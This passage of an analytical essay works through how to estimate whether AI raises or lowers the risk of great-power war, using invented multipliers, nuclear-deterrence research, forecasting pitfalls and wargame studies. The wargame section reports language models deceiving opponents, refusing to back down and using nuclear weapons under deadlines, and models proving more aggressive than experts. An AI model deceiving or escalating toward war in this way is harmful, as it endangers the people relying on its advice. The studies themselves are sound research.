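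Multiplication suits steps in one chain, such as involvement followed by escalation. The risks from separate routes to war should be added. Suppose the 0.5% hazard consists of 0.2% from preventive war, 0.2% from accidents and 0.1% from everything else. If AI doubles the risk of preventive war, the total rises to 0.7%, a multiplier of 1.4. Doubling the risk from accidents has the same effect. If AI does both, the total rises to 0.9%, which is 1.8 times the original, whereas multiplying 1.4 by 1.4 would give 1.96.

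Adding the changes from the four invented channels gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7, compared with 1.56 from multiplying. This raises the ten-year risk from 7.5% to 8.2%. Multiplication gives the lower figure because it assumes that better intelligence and verification also reduce the extra danger that AI creates.

Sometimes neither adding nor multiplying the separate effects gives the combined effect. *Power for tests of interaction* includes two hypothetical examples. In one, two causes each triple the odds of a disease, but together they multiply the odds by 12, not 9. In the other, one cause triples the odds and the other multiplies them by 6, but together they also multiply them by only 6. Assuming that there is no interaction isn't enough, because *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when two factors both cause an outcome, the effect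 of one must vary with the other on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales.

The channels through which AI affects the risk of war could interact to raise or lower it. A fast shift of power might make agreements unworkable, and better intelligence might then only alarm the declining state. Verified agreements to share the gains from AI might instead make the shift less dangerous.

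| Interaction | Changed multipliers | Product | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.56 | 7.5% |
| A fast power shift undermines the helpful channels | Intelligence 1.1, verification 1.0 | 2.38 | 11.3% |
| Verified agreements soften the power shift | Power shift 1.2 | 1.04 | 5.1% |

The 11.3% is higher than the 10.3% from ignoring the helpful channels, because better intelligence now raises the risk. In the last row, the risk is almost back to its level in the comparison world.

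Kempkey and colleagues leave interactions between pathways out of their models and acknowledge that this could bias their estimate of the total effect in either direction. The estimate is too low if pathways reinforce each other, but they could count the same danger more than once if one cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities, drives several pathways.

Uncertainties about different channels can also be linked. Suppose the power-shift multiplier is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6, and the intelligence multiplier 0.6 or 1.0. Their averages are the 1.8 and 0.8 used above, and if the two are independent, the average product is 1.44. But rapid AI progress might bring both a large shift of power and excellent intelligence, while slow progress brings neither. The product is then either 2.6 × 0.6 or 1.0 × 1.0, which averages 1.28. If secrecy instead makes both channels turn out badly together,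 the product is either 2.6 × 1.0 or 1.0 × 0.6, which averages 1.6. A researcher can allow for such links by calculating the product for each scenario before averaging.

### Sign, median and expected effect

The question of whether AI makes war more likely can mean three things:

- Is AI more likely to raise the risk than to lower it?
- What is the median multiplier, the value that the true one is equally likely to fall above or below?
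- What is the expected effect, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities?

The first two questions have closely related answers, because if AI is more likely to raise the risk, the median multiplier must be above 1. The expected effect, though, can have a different sign.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, considers a period in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster. He suggests that, knowing little else, we might think the risk of war is as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold. If the annual risk is 1% today, it would become either 0.1% or 10%, giving an expected risk of 5.05%. That is about five times today's risk, even though a rise and a fall are equally likely, because the rise would add 9 percentage points and the fall would remove only 0.9.

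Over ten years, the risk is about 1% in the good case and 65% in the bad one, an average of 33%, compared with 9.6% if nothing changes. Applying the average annual hazard of 5.05% to all ten years would give 40%, which is too high because neither case has that hazard. The researcher should calculate the ten-year risk in each case first, then average the two.

The expected increase comes from assuming that AI would either multiply or divide the risk by the same factor. If AI were instead equally likely to raise or lower the 1% annual risk by 0.9 percentage points, the risk would become 1.9% or 0.1%, and the expected risk would stay at 1%. Uncertainty about the sign is therefore not enough to determine the expected effect.

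Thinking in ratios makes sense when the present risk is low, because the risk can't fall below zero but could rise a lot. However, a tenfold rise is a strong assumption, since at 10% a year war would probably break out within seven years. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence might think the risk could at most triple. With even odds of 0.1% and 3%, the expected risk would be 1.55%, still an increase but a much smaller one.

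The sign of the effect also depends on the starting point. Cotton-Barratt starts with today's risk and asks what AI will do to it. A historian might instead take today's risk of 1% as given and ask what it would be if nobody had developed AI. If AI is as likely to have cut the risk tenfold as to have raised it tenfold, the risk without AI would be 10% or 0.1%, which again averages 5.05%. The same even odds now imply that AI has lowered the expected risk by about 4 percentage points.

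Each calculation treats the risk in one world as known and puts all the uncertainty into the other. Cotton-Barratt's version suits a forecaster asking about further progress, because today's risk is the more natural one to treat as known. A historian can't settle the question with even odds on a ratio, and needs independent evidence about how dangerous a world without AI would have been.

Few people think a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall are the only possibilities, so we can instead assume that the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier has a normal distribution. If the logarithm has standard deviation s, the mean multiplier is the median times exp[(s ln 10)²/2]. With a median of 1 and s = 0.5, the multiplier has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.32 and 3.2, and its mean is about 1.94.

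| Median multiplier | s | Chance that AI lowers risk | Mean multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 58% | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.89 |

Someone with the beliefs in the second row thinks AI will probably make war less likely but still expects it to raise the hazard by 55% on average. The last row has the same median, but very bad outcomes are less likely, so AI is expected to lower the hazard on average. Two people who seem to disagree about the sign may therefore agree about what will probably happen and disagree only about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

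### The cost of assuming the sign

If a researcher starts with a median of 1 and s = 0.5 but discards every multiplier below 1, the mean rises from 1.94 to about 3.40. With a baseline hazard of 0.5% a year, the expected hazard with AI rises from 0.97% to 1.70%. Counting them as exactly 1 instead of discarding them raises the mean to 2.20.

This can happen by accident when researchers ask experts how much AI will raise the risk of war, because experts who think it will lower the risk have no way to say so. Some may answer zero, which records a multiplier below 1 as 1, and others may skip the question, which leaves out their estimate.

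*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised American agencies for using deliberately high estimates of cancer risk. Such exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and each is set at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For AI and war, setting each of the four multipliers only 25% too high would make the product about 2.4 times its correct value.

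Exaggeration can also put risks in the wrong order. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, one twice as dangerous as the other. If an agency overstates the risk of the more dangerous one twofold and the risk of the safer one tenfold, it will regulate the safer one more strictly. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it presumed more harm from unfamiliar uses than from familiar ones. It might restrict AI inspection of missile sites because little is known about it, while leaving chatbots in intelligence work alone.

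### Whether to presume harm

An estimate that allows both signs can show which uses of AI to speed up. In the four-channel example, lowering the intelligence multiplier from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce the ten-year risk from 7.5% to 6.6%. Lowering the power-shift multiplier from 1.8 to 1.5 instead would reduce it to 6.3%. A funder could compare these reductions with each project's cost. If the estimate allowed no multiplier below 1, the intelligence project would appear to have no benefit.

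Helpful uses also lower the risk by more when the harmful ones are very dangerous. Cutting the annual hazard by 20% lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 0.5%, but by 0.22 points if it starts at 1.08%. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* reports that epidemiologists consider such absolute differences more relevant than ratios for deciding how to allocate treatments. People who are very worried about AI therefore have the most reason to look for multipliers below 1.

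The main argument for presuming harm is that the dangers may arrive before the benefits. Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to increase before AI tools for negotiation or arms inspection are strong and trusted enough to help. This is plausible because a state can use a new weapon as soon as its own army trusts it, while both rivals have to trust an inspection system.

The order in which the channels start can make a large difference. In the table below, the harmful channels multiply the hazard by 2.16 and the helpful ones by 0.72, but they don't always start at the same time.

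| Harmful channels start | Helpful channels start | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Never | 10.3% |
| Year 1 | Year 6 | 8.9% |
| Year 1 | Year 1 | 7.5% |
| Year 6 | Year 1 | 5.5% |

If Cotton-Barratt is right about the order, a ten-year estimate should be higher than 7.5%. But a signed estimate can account for the delay by keeping the helpful multipliers at 1 until the helpful tools arrive. Presuming harm for the whole period would be accurate only if none of those tools arrived within the decade. Some may arrive early. For example, a government doesn't need its rival's trust to use AI to analyse satellite images.

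A second argument is that planners should prepare for the worse case, as people do when they buy insurance. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. Buying that insurance is sensible even for people who think a fire is unlikely. Likewise, a government that thinks AI will probably lower the risk of war can still pay for a hotline.

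Planning only for the worst case can make war more likely. Suppose one policy gives a known hazard of war of 1% a year. Another gives a 90% chance of a 0.2% hazard and a 10% chance of a 5% hazard, so its expected hazard is 0.68%. A planner who looks only at the worst case would choose the first policy, even though its risk of war over ten years is 9.6%, compared with 5.8% for the second.

Wars differ in size, and the 5% world might also have deadlier wars, in which case the planner should compare expected deaths. Caution is also easier to justify when a decision is hard to reverse. If a government will learn in the next five years whether automated missile defences are safe, it may be wise to wait before installing them, even if their expected effect today is zero. Both are good reasons for a cautious policy, but neither makes AI more likely to cause a war.

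Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989) defended caution against critics of cancer regulation. He pointed out that unlikely but very high values can matter a great deal. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of homes exceeded that level, so an estimate of the average based on a typical home would have been far too low.

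This is a strong objection to using the median or the most likely value, but the expected value already gives very high values their proper weight. Finkel also warned that risk assessments leave things out, such as the fumes people breathe while showering in contaminated water. An estimate of AI's effect on war will probably leave out some channels too, but they may not all be harmful. A researcher could add a multiplier for unknown channels with a median of 1 and s = 0.2, which would raise the expected hazard by about 11% without assuming a sign.

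Finkel proposed publishing the whole range of possible risks with their probabilities, then choosing openly how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to report the range, though they thought most decisions should rest on the expected value. Neither proposal justifies leaving out the outcomes in which AI lowers the risk of war.

Rendall and colleagues show that the case for a cautious policy doesn't require an estimate that AI raises the risk of war. They think it is very hard to predict how AGI would affect international relations, but they still advise the United States not to provoke a race to build it, because the country could lose the race, racing could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. The argument about war compares a world in which states race with one in which they don't, so it could be right even if AI lowered the risk of war overall.

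### The transition and the years after it

The multipliers can change once the transition to powerful AI is over. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step risks, which spike around a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and state risks, which build up as long as the world remains vulnerable. The fear that a rival will reach AGI first is closer to a step risk, because it should fade once the balance of power has settled. False alarms are a state risk because they can happen every year.

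Suppose the transition takes ten years, and the multipliers then change as follows.

| Channel | Years 1–10 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of power | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Faster crises | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Better intelligence | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Verification | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Product | 1.56 | 0.50 |

AI raises the ten-year risk from 4.9% to 7.5% and the twenty-year risk from 9.5% to 9.8%, but it lowers the thirty-year risk from 14.0% to 12.1%. The sign of the effect changes after about 21 years, and averaging the multipliers over the whole period would hide this change.

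The spread of nuclear weapons offers some evidence for this pattern. In *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries' nuclear weapons programmes with the start of militarised conflicts. The closer a state came to getting the bomb, the greater its risk of being attacked. The risk fell sharply once it had the bomb, but not below the risk for states that had never sought nuclear weapons.

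If AI followed that pattern exactly, the later years would never offset the added risk of the transition. But states that seek nuclear weapons often have dangerous enemies already, so states without a programme may be a poor comparison. A state that built the bomb might have faced more attacks in the long run if it had never had a programme.

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that states that had recently acquired nuclear weapons were more likely to respond to military challenges, and their rivals were more likely to respond to challenges from them. Over time, the effect reversed. This suggests that governments can learn to handle a dangerous technology, although Horowitz studied militarised disputes, most of which never become wars.

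Countries may find it harder to adjust to AI than to nuclear weapons because AI keeps improving, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon is a single, clear step. If new advances keep upsetting the balance of power, the power-shift multiplier might stay at 1.8. The product in later years would then be 0.91 instead of 0.50, and AI would lower the total risk only after about 70 years.

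## Test the sign against evidence

The multipliers in the last examples are invented, but evidence could narrow the plausible range. The nearest precedent is nuclear weapons, because scholars have argued for decades about what would have happened without them.

### The Cold War without nuclear weapons

Many strategists credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), objected that this assumes there would have been a war without them. (He is a different person from Karl Mueller of RAND, who writes about preventive attacks on AI programmes.)

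Winston Churchill believed that only the atomic bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. John Mueller replied that American industry would have been enough to deter an invasion. Even if the Soviet Union had overrun Western Europe, it couldn't have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing it down, as the Americans had done to their enemies after 1941. Soviet leaders knew how much the United States could produce, because during the Second World War it had sent them 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier.

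Mueller also doubted that nuclear weapons had made the superpowers more careful. Stalin at least tolerated North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, although the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons. The American response showed how easily a small war could grow, and Mueller thought this would have discouraged further adventures even without the bomb. He compared a nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and another world war to jumping from the fifth, since the first is more frightening but hardly anyone who enjoys life would do either.

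In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply in the same issue of *International Security*, Jervis thought the difference between the floors mattered a great deal. Most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War, many later prospered, and the war didn't destroy the Allies. In a conventional war, at least one side can hope to gain. A nuclear war could ruin both sides within days or hours, perhaps before they could negotiate.

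Jervis also questioned whether a Cold War without nuclear weapons would have stayed as calm as Mueller imagined. The superpowers would almost certainly have worked hard to find a way to win without heavy losses. Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967 had shown that quick victories were possible, and over several decades one side might have come to believe it could win one too.

Jervis and Mueller agreed on more than their titles suggest. Jervis accepted that great powers had less to gain from war than in the past, and that Hitler was exceptional in being willing to risk so much. Mueller accepted that nuclear weapons could help prevent a war in extreme circumstances, such as the rise of another Hitler or a state's desperate fear of losing an arms race. He called this benefit "purely theoretical" because those circumstances never arose.

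An estimate of risk has to include such circumstances even if they never arose. Imagine that 90% of possible Cold Wars have cautious leaders and a 2% risk of world war, with or without nuclear weapons. In the other 10%, a reckless leader takes power, and the risk is 60% without the weapons and 20% with them. Nuclear weapons cut the overall risk from 7.8% to 3.8%, although they make no difference in nine Cold Wars out of ten. So even if Mueller is right about the Cold War that happened, someone in 1945 could have been right to expect the weapons to roughly halve the risk.

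The dispute also affects how dangerous AI looks. AI that finds missile submarines could remove an important restraint on war if Jervis is right that the certainty of mutual destruction matters. It threatens peace less if peace rests mainly on satisfaction with the status quo and the fear of another long war. Mueller's argument may fit the present less well than it fitted 1988, because he thought both superpowers were content with what they had, whereas China wants to control Taiwan.

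### Statistics on nuclear weapons

Researchers can compare pairs of states that have nuclear weapons with pairs that don't, instead of imagining a world without nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did.

Earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that they were not significantly less likely to fight a war, and were neither more nor less likely to have smaller conflicts. Nuclear states had more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear states, but not more wars.

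An estimate that large should have raised suspicion. Bell and Miller (2013) reran the 2009 study with its author's data and code, and found a computational error that exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. They also pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. For example, most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. For smaller conflicts, the result also depends on whether researchers account for how often two states clashed before they had nuclear weapons.

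Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021) criticised both studies for comparing nuclear states with pairs from which we can learn very little about them. Their data show the problem. A pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year, and conflict scores in these data range from 0 to 7.

| Pairs of states, 1954–2010 | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
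| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs score about 25 times as high on average as non-nuclear pairs. But most non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason or opportunity to fight. Some nuclear pairs are just as uninformative. France and Britain, for example, are allies and would probably have stayed at peace without the bomb.

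There are therefore very few useful cases. Suppose that states as hostile as the nuclear pairs would fight one war every 500 pair-years without nuclear weapons. We would then expect about 2.2 wars in 1,115 pair-years. The data include at least one, the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, which reached the usual threshold of 1,000 deaths. If that was the only war, the data are consistent with nuclear weapons having no effect, since the chance of seeing no more than one war would be about 35%. But they are also consistent with nuclear weapons preventing nine wars out of ten, since there would still be a 20% chance of at least one. A finding of "not significantly less likely" therefore doesn't mean that the weapons had no effect.

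Bailo and Goldsmith came closer to building a comparison world by using a method called synthetic control. To estimate how much India and Pakistan would have clashed without nuclear weapons, they combined several other pairs of states into an artificial pair that never acquired them. The estimated effect of the weapons is the difference between the real pair's later conflicts and the artificial pair's. They used this method to test the "stability-instability paradox", the theory that nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war but encourage smaller conflicts, on three pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three fitted the theory.

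Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, later reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found little support for the idea that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive, but strong evidence that nuclear states are less often targets of military disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results conflict because researchers overlooked indirect fighting. They find that such fighting is significantly more likely between two nuclear states. Nuclear weapons could therefore make direct attacks rarer and indirect conflicts more common, and a study that measured only one of these would miss part of the effect.

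Similar statistics for AI would be even harder to interpret. Researchers can usually date when a state acquired nuclear weapons, but AI arrives gradually and the great powers are adopting it at about the same time. Researchers would have to build an artificial US–China pair without AI from data on real states that AI hardly affects, and these are unlikely to resemble great powers. Statistics are more useful for estimating the effect of a single channel, as in the study of spy satellites, than the total effect on great-power war.

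### Why conditional forecasts mislead

One could instead ask forecasters how likely a great-power war is if AI advances quickly and how likely it is if AI advances slowly, then subtract. But the difference can have the wrong sign even if every forecast is accurate, because war can also affect AI. A war over Taiwan, for example, could destroy the chip factories that fast progress depends on.

Suppose the risk of war is 10% and AI has no effect on it. The chance of fast AI is 50% if there is no war, but only 10% if there is one. Out of 1,000 possible futures, we would expect the following:

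| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No war | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The probability of war is 10 out of 460, or 2.2%, given fast AI, and 90 out of 540, or 16.7%, given slow AI. By assumption, fast AI prevents no wars, but comparing these figures makes it appear to prevent almost nine-tenths of them. The forecasts are right, but they differ because war interrupts AI progress, so a future with fast AI is probably one in which no war has interrupted it.

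Comparing the risk of war by how AI turns out can hide a real danger. Suppose AI is equally likely to start on a fast or a slow path, and the risk of war is 16% on the fast path and 8% on the slow one. If war on the fast path slows AI progress 80% of the time, the probability of war is about 3.7% given that AI turns out fast and 18.4% given that it turns out slow. Fast AI progress then appears to cut the risk by four-fifths, although it actually doubles it.

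The error can also go the other way, since governments at war might spend much more on AI. If AI still has no effect on war, but war raises the chance of fast AI from 50% to 70%, the probability of war is 13.5% given fast AI and 6.3% given slow AI. A researcher would therefore need to know how war affects AI before correcting the forecasts.

A better question puts AI first and war second:

> If AI has passed [a stated test] by the end of 2027 and no great-power war has begun by then, what is the probability that one begins between 2028 and 2037? What is the probability if neither has happened by the end of 2027?

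A war in 2030 can't affect whether AI passed a test in 2027, so this wording removes most of the reverse causation. Forecasters can also eventually score their answers, though only for the condition that comes true. But the new question leaves out any war that begins before 2028, including a preventive war to stop a rival from passing the test. An earlier test date would leave out fewer wars, but the test may then only distinguish slightly different kinds of AI.

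The reworded question also doesn't remove causes that affect both AI and war. Suppose relations between the great powers are equally likely to be tense or calm. In tense worlds, AI has a 70% chance of passing the test and the later risk of war is 15%. In calm worlds, those figures are 30% and 5%. Even if AI has no effect of its own, the probability of war is 12% when AI passes the test and 8% when it doesn't. Fast AI progress looks dangerous here because rivalry both speeds it up and makes war more likely.

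To remove the influence of rivalry, the question has to give AI's pace a cause that has nothing to do with politics:

> Suppose researchers discover on 1 January 2027 that current methods cannot produce better AI, and progress stops for ten years. Every government learns of this immediately. What is the probability of a great-power war before 2037, and what would it be without this obstacle?

This version also counts preventive wars, which the obstacle would make pointless, but nobody can ever check the answer about the imaginary obstacle. A survey could include both questions, because forecasters can learn from the results of the first, and the second is closer to what the researcher wants to know.

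The Metaculus forecasts and Atlantic Council surveys described earlier estimate how likely war is, but not how that likelihood depends on AI. There doesn't seem to be any published survey in which experts estimate the risk of great-power war both with AI and in a clearly described world without it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which people responded to a crisis over the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. This supports the argument that leaders' beliefs matter, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the more aggressive recommendations. People who already favour tough policies may also be quicker to believe in such an advantage.

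### Wargames and language models

One advantage of wargames over history is that researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one thing. What they change determines whether a game provides evidence about the sign of AI's effect.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led Green State, a fictional nuclear power, in a crisis over a small ally's territorial dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told how much AI Purple State had.

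In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response. The group that didn't know its rival's AI capabilities put more emphasis on diplomacy. Players in the other group worried that Purple State's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack.

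CSIS takes the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of uncertainty about AI rather than of AI itself. It was also small. If uncertainty had raised the share of players who chose some military option from 30% to 50%, an experiment of this size would have found a significant difference only about a fifth of the time. The organisers had also decided in advance that Purple State would keep escalating, so the game could show how players respond to escalation, but not whether AI makes a rival less likely to escalate.

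Other experiments let language models make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study mentioned earlier, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both models moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model it was an accident.

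The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Full strategic nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline but won 75% when there was one. It seemed passive in the open-ended games and became far more willing to use nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

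These results are a reason to test models under time pressure before a government relies on their advice. They don't show whether AI makes war more likely, because no human leaders played the same games. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. Jervis thought even the Cuban Missile Crisis looked more like a compromise than an American victory.

The number of games is also small. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. If each game were a coin toss, the chance of a complete reversal like this would be about 3% for any one pair of models and about 9% for at least one of the three pairs. Newer models might behave differently.

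In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used a much simpler design and collected far more answers. He wrote five scenarios resembling recent or possible wars, including an invasion of a self-governing island. In each, he varied seven facts, such as the chance of a quick victory and the expected number of deaths. He gave each of the 640 resulting versions to GPT-4o mini 100 times, asking it to rate how strongly it favoured invasion from 0 to 100.

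The average answer was 34.9, and about a fifth of answers were above 50. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy losses, economic damage and international condemnation lowered it by smaller amounts. A closing window of opportunity made little difference in most scenarios, even though fear of a closing window drives preventive war.

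When he tried other models, average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Changing the model could therefore matter more than changing the odds of victory, so it is hard to treat "AI advice" as a single cause of war. The design includes no human answers, so 35 could be higher or lower than the score a president would give.

Payne describes a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' responses. This is some evidence that handing decisions to those models would have raised the risk. But governments are more likely to use models as advisers, in which case the models' aggressiveness would affect the risk only if their advice influenced leaders.

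| Experiment | Who decides | What varies | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 experienced people | Whether players know the rival's AI capabilities | No |
| Payne | Three language models | Opponent, scenario and deadline | No |
| Chupilkin | Language models | Seven facts about a proposed war, and the model | No |

A more useful experiment would randomly assign teams of experienced officials to play the same crisis with or without an AI adviser, against an opponent who is free to respond, and count how many games ended in war. If 10% of games ended in war without AI and 20% with it, researchers would need about 200 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 3,200 per group to detect a fall from 10% to 8%, so a few dozen games could reveal a very harmful adviser but not a slightly helpful one.

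Even 3,200 games would measure only what happens once a crisis has begun. Suppose AI advisers raise the chance that a crisis leads to war from 1% to 1.5%, but better intelligence reduces the number of crises in 20 years from ten to five. The risk of war over those 20 years then falls from 9.6% to 7.3%, even though the experiment correctly shows that the advisers make each crisis more dangerous.

Mathematical models of an AI race have a different weakness. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, but they don't provide evidence that the assumptions are true. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. In its simplest version, both countries would do best economically by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding decisive new weapons or preemptive strikes to the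 model makes the rivalry worse, while adding dangers that threaten both countries can make cooperation possible.

### A checklist for published estimates

Anyone judging a claim that AI raises or lowers the risk of great-power war can ask six questions.

1. What is the comparison world, and how does it come about? If the claim rests on a wargame, check whether any of the players were without AI.
2. When does the period begin and end? Look for wars the dates exclude, such as a preventive war just before AGI arrives.
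3. Where does the baseline come from, and does it already include AI? A forecast that is conditional on fast or slow AI may also include the effect of war on AI.
4. Could the method have found an effect of either sign?
5. Does the estimate give a range of possible effects with their probabilities, and is the headline number the median or the average?
6. What evidence would change the sign?

The last question is easiest to answer with a specific test. A researcher who is 60% sure that AI raises the risk might plan a trial comparing intelligence analysts who use chatbots with analysts who don't. Before the trial, she might say that fewer false reports from the chatbot group would be three times as likely if AI lowers the risk as they would be if AI raises it. If the trial had that result, her confidence that AI raises the risk should fall from 60% to about 33%.
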